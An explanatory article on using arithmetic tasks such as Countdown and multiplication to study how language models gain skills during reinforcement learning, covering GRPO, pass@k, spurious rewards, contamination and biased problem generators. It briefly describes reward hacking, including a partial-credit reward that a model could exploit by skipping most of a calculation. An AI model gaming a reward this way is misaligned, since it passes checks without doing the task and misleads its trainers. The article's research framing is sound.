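# Arithmetic tasks as a testbed for how language models acquire skills in reinforcement learning

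## How is a language model trained on arithmetic by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it make attempts, scoring each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system to make higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers of language models first used it mainly to make chatbots more helpful. Since 2025, many researchers have also applied it to small models and small problems, such as long multiplication or the numbers game Countdown, in which a player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. They use these problems to study how a skill forms, since nobody needs a language model to solve them. A short program can check every answer, and researchers can control the difficulty and test copies of the model saved during training to see what it could do at each stage.

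### Writing one token at a time

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. After "30 − 25 =", for example, a decent model might assign 95% to "5" and spread the rest over other tokens. To produce text, the software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token, so the same question usually gets the same answer. Reinforcement learning needs this randomness because it compares different answers to the same question.

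The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The token probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

A base model is a language model that has been through only the first and largest stage of training, in which the sole objective is to predict text. For each token in the training text, the weights are adjusted slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from one such model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, for the RL experiment that most of the arithmetic studies imitate on a small scale. According to the paper's supplement, the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. So a base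 model has already learned a lot when RL begins, and its training text probably included a lot of arithmetic.

The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. It can help because each new token depends on all the text so far. Once the model has written "30 − 25 = 5", it can use the 5 in the next step without working it out again.

### Imitation and reward

Two common ways to train a base model further are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, developers collect questions and good answers, then train the model to reproduce the answers token by token, much as in the first stage of training. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, solved 44.2% of unseen Countdown problems after SFT on a Countdown training set, before any RL.

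SFT requires a person or program to write the answers, and it trains the model to imitate the way they are written. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT in their main experiment because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover on its own. They pointed out that human solutions often leave out the steps of checking and reconsidering.

RL doesn't use the written answers. The model produces its own, and training requires only a way to score them. When a program decides whether an answer is correct, researchers call the program a verifier and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The main alternative is to score answers with a second neural network. Guo and colleagues avoided this for reasoning problems because they had found such scorers prone to reward hacking, in which the model earns reward in a way its designers did not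 intend.

### One training step on Countdown

The version of Countdown in these experiments is stricter than the television game, which gives points for coming close. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), for instance, each problem supplies a target and three or four whole numbers between 1 and 99. The model has to write an expression that equals the target, using every number exactly once and only the operations +, −, × and ÷. Problems are easy to generate in large numbers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a program that generated 50,000 of them.

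*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can illustrate the whole procedure. The numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which simplifies to 8 × 4.

The training step begins with a prompt. In *Mini-R1* (2025), a tutorial that walks through a complete Countdown run in code, the prompt states the numbers, the target and the rules, and asks for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final equation inside another. The model then answers the same prompt several times, with different random draws. Each complete answer is a rollout. Suppose there are eight:

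- Two end in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.
- One ends in 25 + 30 ÷ 3 − 4, which uses all the numbers and comes to 31.
- One ends in 25 + 3 + 4, which does equal 32 but leaves out the 30.
- Four go wrong in duller ways.

Next, the verifier in *Mini-R1* takes the expression from between the answer tags, lists the numbers in it and compares them with the numbers in the problem. It rejects anything that contains characters other than digits, operators, brackets, full stops and spaces. Then it evaluates the expression and gives a reward of 1 if the result matches the target, and 0 otherwise. The rollout that reached 31 gets 0 even though it was close, and so does the one that left out the 30. The verifier needs no stored solution, so any valid expression passes, including 4 × (3 + 30 − 25). It doesn't check whether the reasoning was sound.

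Now the eight rewards have to become a change in the weights. Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. The score is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero.

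The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the two correct rollouts more probable and the tokens in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages. Without its safeguards, this is roughly SFT on the model's own answers, with each answer's loss multiplied by its advantage, which may be negative. One safeguard, clipping, removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the model wrote the rollout.

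A real training step does this for many problems at once. Guo and colleagues used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per step, and trained for 10,400 steps. *Mini-R1* used 8 rollouts per problem and 450 steps.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. In one successful rollout printed in *Mini-R1*, the model has to make 78 from 39, 16 and 55. It first tries 55 + 39 − 16, which is correct, but miscalculates the result as 68. Two lines later it tries 55 − 16 + 39, gets 78, and receives the full reward. The update makes everything in the rollout more likely, including the arithmetic error. The method relies on averaging over thousands of rollouts, in which such errors should appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

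Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65; if four are correct, each of them has an advantage of +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a bias and mentions a proposal to drop the division. The book also notes that dropping it reduces the weight of problems with many failures and a few successes, and those successes may be just what the model should learn from. In the example, the lone success would have an advantage of 0.875 and each success in the evenly split group would have 0.5, so the ratio between them would fall from 2.65 to 1.75.

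### When a group teaches nothing

Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the problem, and the computation used for the eight rollouts is wasted. The same happens when all eight are right. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO that occurs when problems are too easy or too hard, and also when the model's answers have become too similar.

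The chance that a group of rollouts contains a success depends on p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. If the rollouts are independent, a group of eight contains no success with probability (1 − p)⁸. At p = 1% this is 0.923, so 92.3% of groups are wasted and only 7.7% contain a success.

A success rate of about 1% before training is realistic. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 1.3% on four-number Countdown before training. If each attempt at every problem had that chance of success, about 9.9% of groups of eight attempts at the same problem would contain a success. Real problems vary in difficulty, which can only lower this percentage because more of the successes fall in the same groups, those for the easier problems.

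A larger group of 64 rollouts yields at least one success 47% of the time on a problem with p = 1%, but it takes eight times as much compute as a group of eight. Using easier problems helps more, up to a point. A group of eight contains both right and wrong answers 57% of the time at p = 10% and 99% of the time at p = 50%, but the chance falls back to 57% at p = 90%. Most of what the model can learn therefore comes from problems it solves sometimes but not reliably, a range that researchers call its edge of competence.

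The same calculation gives the field one of its standard measurements. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled answers. For a single problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and for a set of problems it is the average of these values. With p = 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@8 is the 7.7% above, and pass@32 is 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%. A model that looks hopeless on one attempt can look fairly capable on 32, with no change to its weights.

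The ranking of two models by pass@k on a set of problems can reverse as k increases. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two imaginary models on three problems. The first solves them with probabilities 0.1%, 70% and 90%, the second with 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 53% of the problems on average and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the first solves 67% and the second 84%, because the first still almost never solves its hard problem while the second has some chance on all three. Researchers disagree about whether a high pass@k proves that a model already had a skill.

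Measuring pass@k takes some care, since nobody knows p and one has to estimate it from samples. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives answers that are too low on average. The better way is to draw more than k samples, say n, of which c turn out correct, and to compute the chance that k samples picked from that pool would include a correct one:

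pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If 1 of 100 samples is correct, the estimate of pass@32 is 32%, because a random choice of 32 samples includes the correct one 32% of the time. This is higher than the true pass@32 of 27.5% for a model with a true p of 1%. But such a model will often produce no correct samples in 100, and then the estimate is zero. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 27.5%.

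### Format, drift and saved copies

Many of the experiments add a format reward to the basic recipe. The model receives it for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right tags, so that the verifier can find the answer. Guo and colleagues gave it the same weight as the reward for correctness. With a format reward, eight wrong rollouts can still produce non-zero advantages if some follow the format better than others, but the model learns only layout from them.

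The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, usually an earlier version of itself. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is optional. Guo and colleagues gave it a small weight of 0.001, and the GPT-2 experiment in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* left it out.

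The main alternatives to GRPO are PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward, and REINFORCE, which is older and simpler. Gandhi and colleagues chose PPO for its stability but had the impression that all three performed about equally well.

The last ingredient is a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. *Mini-R1* saved one every 25 steps over a run that took about six hours on four high-end graphics processors. Checkpoints make the method useful for research because a researcher can go back to any of them, give it the same test problems as the others, read its chains of thought or look at its weights. A six-hour run is also cheap enough to repeat with one thing changed. Training a large commercial model is too expensive to repeat that way, and outsiders rarely get to see its checkpoints.

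## Why arithmetic, and which arithmetic task?

The usual benchmarks for mathematical ability are fixed sets of exam and competition questions. They lack most of the properties that make arithmetic convenient for RL experiments, so it is hard to tell what a model has learned from training.

An exact check matters because every marking error becomes a training error. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Gym* that benchmarks made from internet text often contain mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, RL rewards the model for giving the same wrong answer. If the program that compares answers doesn't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, RL penalises a correct rollout. A multiplication verifier computes the answer, so it needs no prewritten key, but its code can still have loopholes.

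Fresh problems keep a model from scoring well by remembering the test. Generating many of them also makes measurements more precise. AIME, an American competition exam that many papers use as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year. For a model with a 50% chance on each problem, the standard error of the score is √(0.25 ÷ 30), or about 9 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be luck. With 1,000 generated problems, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

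A fixed benchmark also has a fixed mix of difficulty, and researchers can't get from it the same kind of problem with one more step. With a generator, they can add one digit or one number at a time until the model starts to fail.

Knowing the steps of a solution helps to explain why a model failed. In ordinary maths problems, longer solutions also tend to have a more complicated structure, so it is unclear which of the two caused the failure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-Training Induce Skill Composition?*, chose Countdown because it lets them separate length from structure. Both (A + B) × (C + D) and A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) combine four numbers with three operations, but only the first splits into two independent halves, so comparing a model's results on such expressions shows the effect of structure at equal length.

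Arithmetic answers take little compute to generate, so a model can be tested often during training. Park and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and tested each one on 1,140 problems of the sizes used in training, sampling 32 answers per problem. That is 36,480 answers per checkpoint, which is feasible when each answer has at most 1,024 tokens. Solutions to competition problems can be many times longer.

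### Four kinds of arithmetic problem

Multi-digit addition tests whether a model can carry out one short procedure reliably. To add 347 and 285, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and does the same for the next column. It never has to decide what to try next, so a wrong answer means it made a mistake in one of the steps or lost track of where it was. The number of digits sets the difficulty, and researchers can check whether a model trained on five-digit numbers can add ten-digit ones.

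Multiplication combines two skills, single-digit products and the addition of partial results, and it gets harder much faster than addition as the numbers get longer. The school method for two N-digit numbers needs N² single-digit products, which is 16 for four-digit numbers and 64 for eight-digit numbers. A model that gets each product right 99% of the time would get all 16 right 85% of the time and all 64 right only 53% of the time, even if its additions were perfect. This makes multiplication a good test of whether a model can combine steps it knows into a long calculation. Lucky guesses are very rare because the product of two eight-digit numbers has 15 or 16 digits.

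In Countdown, the individual calculations are easy, but finding the right ones is hard. The game of 24 is the same task with four numbers and a fixed target of 24. Both are useful for studying search, because a model can try a combination, see that it misses the target and try another. But guessing works much better here than in multiplication. According to Park and colleagues, three numbers allow at most 108 different expressions, so a model that tries ten at random in its chain of thought has roughly a 10% chance of finding the solution. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a model improved by trying more combinations, choosing them better or calculating more accurately.

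Word problems add language to the arithmetic. To generate one, a program first draws a dependency graph, in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It then turns the graph into sentences: "Each tray holds 6 more rolls than a box. There are 4 trays. A box holds 5 rolls. How many rolls are on the trays?" The model has to work out that it needs the third sentence first (5 + 6 = 11, then 4 × 11 = 44). A bigger graph makes the calculation longer. Researchers can also move the story from a bakery to a zoo, or add irrelevant facts, without changing the calculation. They can therefore separate difficulty with the arithmetic from difficulty with planning or wording.

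Researchers can take ready-made generators from Reasoning Gym, an open-source library by Stojanovski and colleagues. It has more than 100, each with its own verifier, for tasks that range from arithmetic and algebra to logic, graphs and games. Some settings control difficulty, such as the length of a word or the number of points in a graph. Others change the structure of the problem, or only its presentation, such as the names of variables. Researchers use the library to train models as well as test them, and a later section covers whether skills transfer between its tasks.

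### Rewards from a coin toss

Base models train largely on internet text, which includes many benchmark problems along with their solutions. When those problems are later used to test the model, researchers call the overlap contamination. In 2025, contamination became central to a dispute about what RL does.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With correct rewards, its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points from 49.4%. When each rollout instead had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong answer, and by 13.8 when they rewarded any answer in the right format. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, gained little from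 the random, wrong-answer and format rewards or got worse.

Their explanation was that RL had brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers and was right in 60.9% of those, against 28.0% of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code. More frequent use of code can't be the whole explanation, though, because if every answer had used code and code answers had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

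In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Random rewards push each token up about as often as down, so the pushes should cancel out. But with a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6, while a token at 0.85 never reaches its limit of 1.02 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore holds back increases for less likely tokens but not for very likely ones, so the model writes more of what it already tended to write.

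Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The results for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This difference is hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in Qwen's training text.

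To test RL without contamination, they wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that builds expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step expressions. With correct rewards, performance improved steadily and passed the original model's best-of-16 score. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the gains were small at most on five-step problems and mostly absent on ten-step ones. Rewarding worse answers instead of better ones made performance collapse.

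These experiments had to give up the all-or-nothing reward. Many of the answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for closeness:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This formula can give a high reward to a model that skips most of the calculation. One of their examples is 45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81², which equals 8586.00036544592. Since 45² and 81² add up to 8586, a model that ignored everything between them would receive a reward of 0.9998.

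RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in content as well as freshness. It contains no word problems or proofs, only expressions to evaluate, and Qwen's existing habits may help less with such expressions. So although the partial-prompt test is strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500, the failure of random rewards on RandomCalculation is weaker evidence that memory caused the earlier gains.

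Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues dispute both main explanations. They calculated that the clipping effect is too weak to teach the model anything by itself, and also got gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models. The Llama result is more telling because QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a checkpoint of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on prompts that contained a maths instruction and a string of random tokens, but no question to remember. Its score on held-out maths problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, though the test problems could still have been contaminated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open because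 the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

Part of the gain may have nothing to do with mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than standard evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly evaluated. Shao's team reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% without any training. Fresh arithmetic problems don't protect against this, so an experiment also needs a fair measurement of the original model's performance. A second run with random rewards is an easy way to find out how much of a gain comes from the verifier.

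### When the generator is biased

A problem generator can distort an experiment even if every problem is new. According to Park and colleagues, the usual generator for Countdown problems draws a random arrangement of operations, fills in random operators and numbers, and keeps the problem if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. This procedure strongly favours addition and subtraction.

One cause is that sums can be rearranged. There are 24 ways to order four numbers and five ways to bracket them, so the program can produce A + B + C + D in 24 × 5 = 120 equivalent ways. It can produce A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one way, because any rearrangement changes the calculation.

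The limit on the result adds a second bias. Of the 9,801 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, 4,851 (about half) have a sum of 99 or less, and the same number have a positive difference. Only 473 pairs (about 5%) have a product of 99 or less, and the same number divide to give a whole number. Each × or ÷ therefore becomes about ten times rarer than it would otherwise be. By the same rough reasoning, expressions with two of them become about a hundred times rarer.

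To see the effect on real data, Park and colleagues sorted expressions into patterns, grouping those that differ only in their numbers or in rearrangements that don't change the value. There are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. In a sample of 10,000 problems from TinyZero, an open-source Countdown project, 18 of the 114 patterns never appeared. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on this dataset, its accuracy rose smoothly, but it failed to learn most four-number patterns reliably. The dataset's own test, its last 1,000 problems, could not expose all of these failures because it lacked 36 of the 114 patterns.

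They found another gap in Reasoning Gym's Countdown generator and in an older one. Both allowed only whole numbers as intermediate results. This excludes valid problems such as making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, which is hard even for people. The solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), where 8 ÷ 3 is 2⅔, the bracket comes to ⅓, and 8 ÷ ⅓ is 24.

Their solution was to choose the pattern first. For each pattern, their program inserted random numbers from 1 to 99 and kept the problem if the result was a whole number in the same range. It stopped when it had 4,000 different problems or had tried 10 million combinations. All but 15 patterns reached 4,000, and A × B × C × D ended up with only 188 training problems. This method makes the patterns much more equally common, but A × B × C × D is still easy to spot from its numbers. If four whole numbers have a product below 100, at least two of them must be 4 or smaller,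 so a model could learn to multiply whenever it sees small numbers.

### Leaving room to improve

A good generator is of little use if the model can already solve the problems, so the task needs headroom, the distance between a model's starting score and a perfect one. Thinking Machines' *Using Reinforcement Learning to Solve Math Problems*, a guide to the company's training software, includes an arithmetic exercise for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a base model from 2026, in which the reward should start at 0.66 and reach 1 within the first few steps. The company calls the exercise trivial, and it works well as a check that the software runs. But the model has little of the skill left to acquire, and such a fast rise probably means that it is becoming consistent at something it could already do.

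Standard word problems have also become easy. In the same guide, Qwen3.5-9B passes a training reward of 0.8 within a few steps on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and eventually solves 96.2% of the test problems.

A task's name is a poor guide to how much a model can improve on it. Stojanovski and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic in two experiments. It started at 89.7% in one, where RL added only 6.3 points, and at 29.6% in the other, presumably because the tasks or settings were different. To know how much room there is for improvement, researchers have to measure the model's success at several levels of difficulty before training, with the same prompt and answer format as in the experiment.

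A starting score of zero is also a problem, because the model learns nothing about solving the task from groups without a correct rollout. Mixing easier and harder problems can help. The smallest model that Park and colleagues trained, with 1.5 billion weights, initially solved 2% of three-number Countdown problems and practically no four-number problems, even with 32 attempts each. After training on both sizes together, it succeeded on over 80% of its attempts at four-number problems. The three-number problems presumably supplied its first successes. The researchers used five- and six-number problems only for testing, and even their best models succeeded on fewer than half of their attempts at these, so the scores could still distinguish better models from worse ones.

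The 7-billion-weight model began at 10% on three-number problems, about what it would score by trying ten random expressions per answer. Such a model can write valid expressions and recognise a correct one, but its score is no evidence that it searches better than random guessing.

The difficulty can rise as the model improves. Stojanovski and colleagues tried this on a task of spelling words backwards. They began with three-letter words and made the words longer whenever success exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. The model learned faster and finished with a higher score than one that practised on all lengths from the start. A model can still learn plenty at a 70% success rate, because about 94% of groups of eight rollouts contain both right and wrong answers.

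## What happens during a training run, and why do some models improve more than others?

In January 2025, Pan, Zhang and colleagues published *TinyZero*, a small imitation of DeepSeek's RL experiment that used Countdown and multiplication. They reported that a base model with 3 billion weights learned through RL alone to check its own work and search for solutions, and that anyone could see this happen for less than $30. A model with 0.5 billion weights did not learn to reason.

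The project page has the code, a log of the runs and a link to a Twitter thread, with a paper to follow. It doesn't include how often the model already checked its work before training. Without that figure, it's unclear whether RL created the habit or made an existing one more common. The project also used only Qwen2.5 models, so it couldn't show whether the result depends on the choice of model. Other researchers soon investigated both questions.

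### From layout to retries

The blog post *GRPO, SFT, and teaching reasoning through arithmetic* follows Qwen2.5-3B through one 300-step GRPO run on Countdown. Each answer could earn one point for the right layout and another for a correct equation. At the start, 47% of answers contained an equation that the verifier could read, and 39% hit the token limit, including one that repeated a line of equals signs about 190 times. By the end, 99% contained a readable equation and 4% hit the limit.

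The model probably learned the layout first because it already got the layout right about half the time, so many groups of rollouts contained both readable and unreadable answers. Correct equations were much rarer. Even on the easiest problems, which had three numbers and needed only + and −, the model was right only 12.9% of the time. With four numbers, it was right 3.4% of the time.

*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same order in another run with Qwen2.5-3B. The reward was 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. Until step 88, the model mainly improved its formatting. After that, it made more attempts within each response and earned the full reward more often.

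A layout reward of 0.1 can dominate 88 steps because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and four of them have the right layout. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so those four have an advantage of +1, the same as if the layout had been worth a full point. If one of the four is also correct, its advantage is +2.62, and the other three fall to −0.20. A wrong answer with a good layout therefore gets a positive advantage only when every answer in the group is wrong.

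The answers usually become shorter at first and longer later. In Liu and colleagues' run, they became shorter because training discouraged long wrong answers, including those that never reached a readable equation. The blog post prints what its model wrote at four stages when it had to make 69 from 84, 32 and 47:

- Before training, it rambled for 664 characters and used numbers that weren't in the problem.
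- At step 100, it added 84 and 32 to get 116, subtracted 47 and had the solution.
- At step 200, when answers were shortest, it gave 84 − 32 + 47, which is 99.
- At step 300, it tried 84 + 47, noted that 131 was too high, and went on to find 84 − 47 + 32.

These are single answers, so the differences between them could be luck. But accuracy clearly rose, from 12.9% to 80.2% on the easiest problems and from 3.4% to 44.1% on four-number problems that need only + and −.

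The answer at step 300 resembles what researchers call an "aha moment", in which a model stops, reconsiders and finds a better approach. Length is a poor measure of reasoning, though many researchers took longer answers during training as a sign of such moments. *Reinforcement Learning is all you need* (2025) also trained a model on Countdown and found that the quality of reasoning fell as answers got longer. Liu and colleagues trained a model on competition maths and found that its use of phrases such as "try again" didn't rise and fall with the length of its answers.

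Answer length can also change for reasons that have little to do with retries. Zeng, Huang and colleagues saw the same fall and rise when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, but they traced the fall to RL quickly removing the model's habit of mixing code into its text. The RL algorithm can also lengthen answers. The usual form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so it penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

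### Retries before any training

Liu and colleagues also checked whether base models reconsider their answers before RL. They gave several models 500 competition problems and sampled eight answers per problem at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 40,000 answers per model. They searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again", but not "wait", because it often didn't introduce real reconsideration. Models from three developers used such phrases, the Qwen2.5 models most of all. They found none in Llama-3.1-8B.

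So the model in *TinyZero* probably had the habit before its training began, but a model can have the habit without using it well. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of these phrases appeared in wrong answers. That could partly be because models recheck more on hard problems, which they also get wrong more often. The researchers also found answers in which the model reached the right result and then abandoned it. They think RL mostly makes such reconsideration more effective.

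RL doesn't reliably remove harmful rechecking, though. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained a model with 32 billion weights and often saw it replace a correct result with a wrong one after rechecking it unnecessarily.

### Qwen and Llama under the same training

Models may benefit very differently from RL depending on whether they start with useful habits. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in March 2025 with Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both with PPO for 250 steps on an equal mix of three- and four-number Countdown problems. Both models sampled four rollouts per problem, and each rollout received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, with a bonus of 0.1 for the right format.

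Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60%, while Llama reached about 30%.

The researchers then counted four behaviours in the models' answers. The examples below use the problem of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

- **Verification** is checking a result: "25 + 30 ÷ 3 − 4 is 31, not 32."
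- **Backtracking** is giving up on an approach: "Dividing by 3 doesn't work, so I'll try subtracting first."
- **Subgoal setting** is choosing an intermediate step: "First I need a small number from 30 and 25."
- **Backward chaining** is working back from the target: "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8."

Qwen verified and backtracked more often as its accuracy rose, while Llama rarely did either at any point in training. Before training, Qwen already used all four behaviours more often than both Llama models, even though Llama-3.1-70B is more than 20 times its size. The large Llama model used the behaviours more than the small one but still rarely backtracked, so a larger size doesn't guarantee these behaviours.

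GPT-4o-mini, a language model, read each answer and counted how many times each behaviour occurred. Any mistakes it made would affect the results, and it could only count what the models put into words. This became a problem later in training, when Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A count of written checks would then fall, although the model still had to recognise the solution. (A later section covers how a network might do this internally.) Qwen may have dropped the remarks because this left room for more attempts within the limit of 1,024 tokens.

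Qwen and Llama come from different companies and differ in their training data and much else, so comparing them isn't enough to identify a cause. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits of a single model and repeated the RL.

### Giving Llama better habits

Their first method was priming, a short round of SFT before RL. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 Countdown problems in five styles. One style used only backtracking, three combined it with one other behaviour, and one used all four. They trained the models on 1,000 solutions in one style at a time, then ran the same RL as before. After priming, Llama improved about as much as Qwen, or more.

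During RL, the Llama model that had seen examples of all four behaviours came to use verification and backtracking more, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less. But the model kept using subgoal setting or backward chaining when its examples had paired that behaviour with backtracking alone. Perhaps these two behaviours are of some use in Countdown but add little once a model also checks its results.

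Priming might have helped for other reasons, such as by teaching Llama to write longer answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length in one version and left it empty in another. Llama reached only about 30–35% in both cases, roughly the same as without priming. This rules out both the extra length and fine-tuning on Countdown alone as the cause. Priming with empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

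Llama did just as well when the researchers primed it only with solutions that used the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer, so the correctness of the final answers in Claude's solutions can't explain the gain. The quality of the examples may still matter, because even a failed search shows how to try combinations and compare them with the target, and many of its individual calculations may be right.

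All of these examples came from Countdown. To find out whether they had to, Gandhi and colleagues turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They looked at 200,000 documents from this collection and a similar one and found little verification or backtracking even there. They then used a larger Qwen model to pick out documents that contained the four behaviours and rewrite them as a question, a train of thought and an answer. As a control, they prepared an equal amount of text with very little of these behaviours, rewritten by the same model in the same layout.

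Before RL, the researchers trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of either mathematical text containing the habits or a control text. During RL, Llama caught up with Qwen if it had trained on the text with the habits, but improved only a little if it had trained on the control. So a model can learn the habits from general mathematical text, and neither more mathematics nor the layout is enough to produce the gain. The two texts came from different source documents, though, so they may have differed in other ways too.

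Together, these experiments are good evidence that a model's starting habits affect how much it gains from RL. They are weaker evidence about which habits are needed. All five styles included backtracking, so the results don't show whether verification would have worked without it. The researchers also compared only two model families and stopped after 250 steps, so Llama might have found the habits by itself in a longer run.

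The best amount of backtracking depends on the task. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) trained two Qwen models and a Llama model on example solutions before RL, and varied how often those solutions backtracked. One backtrack per solution worked best for Countdown. Many more worked better for Sudoku, and none worked best for Arc-1D, a set of one-dimensional pattern puzzles.

### Why one style takes over

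A base model may solve the same kind of problem in several ways, but after RL it tends to use mostly one of them. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with two simple tasks and a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights. In Easy Countdown, the model has to make a target number from a given set, using only + and −, and it may leave numbers out. For example, it can make 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7 by answering 7 + 2. In Long Arithmetic, it has to evaluate a long expression with many nested brackets, working from the inside outwards.

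The researchers sorted the answers into patterns. For Easy Countdown, they used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to describe the strategies in them. One strategy was to start with the largest numbers and adjust with smaller ones, and another was to look for a pair that gives the target directly. For Long Arithmetic, they counted the lines of working.

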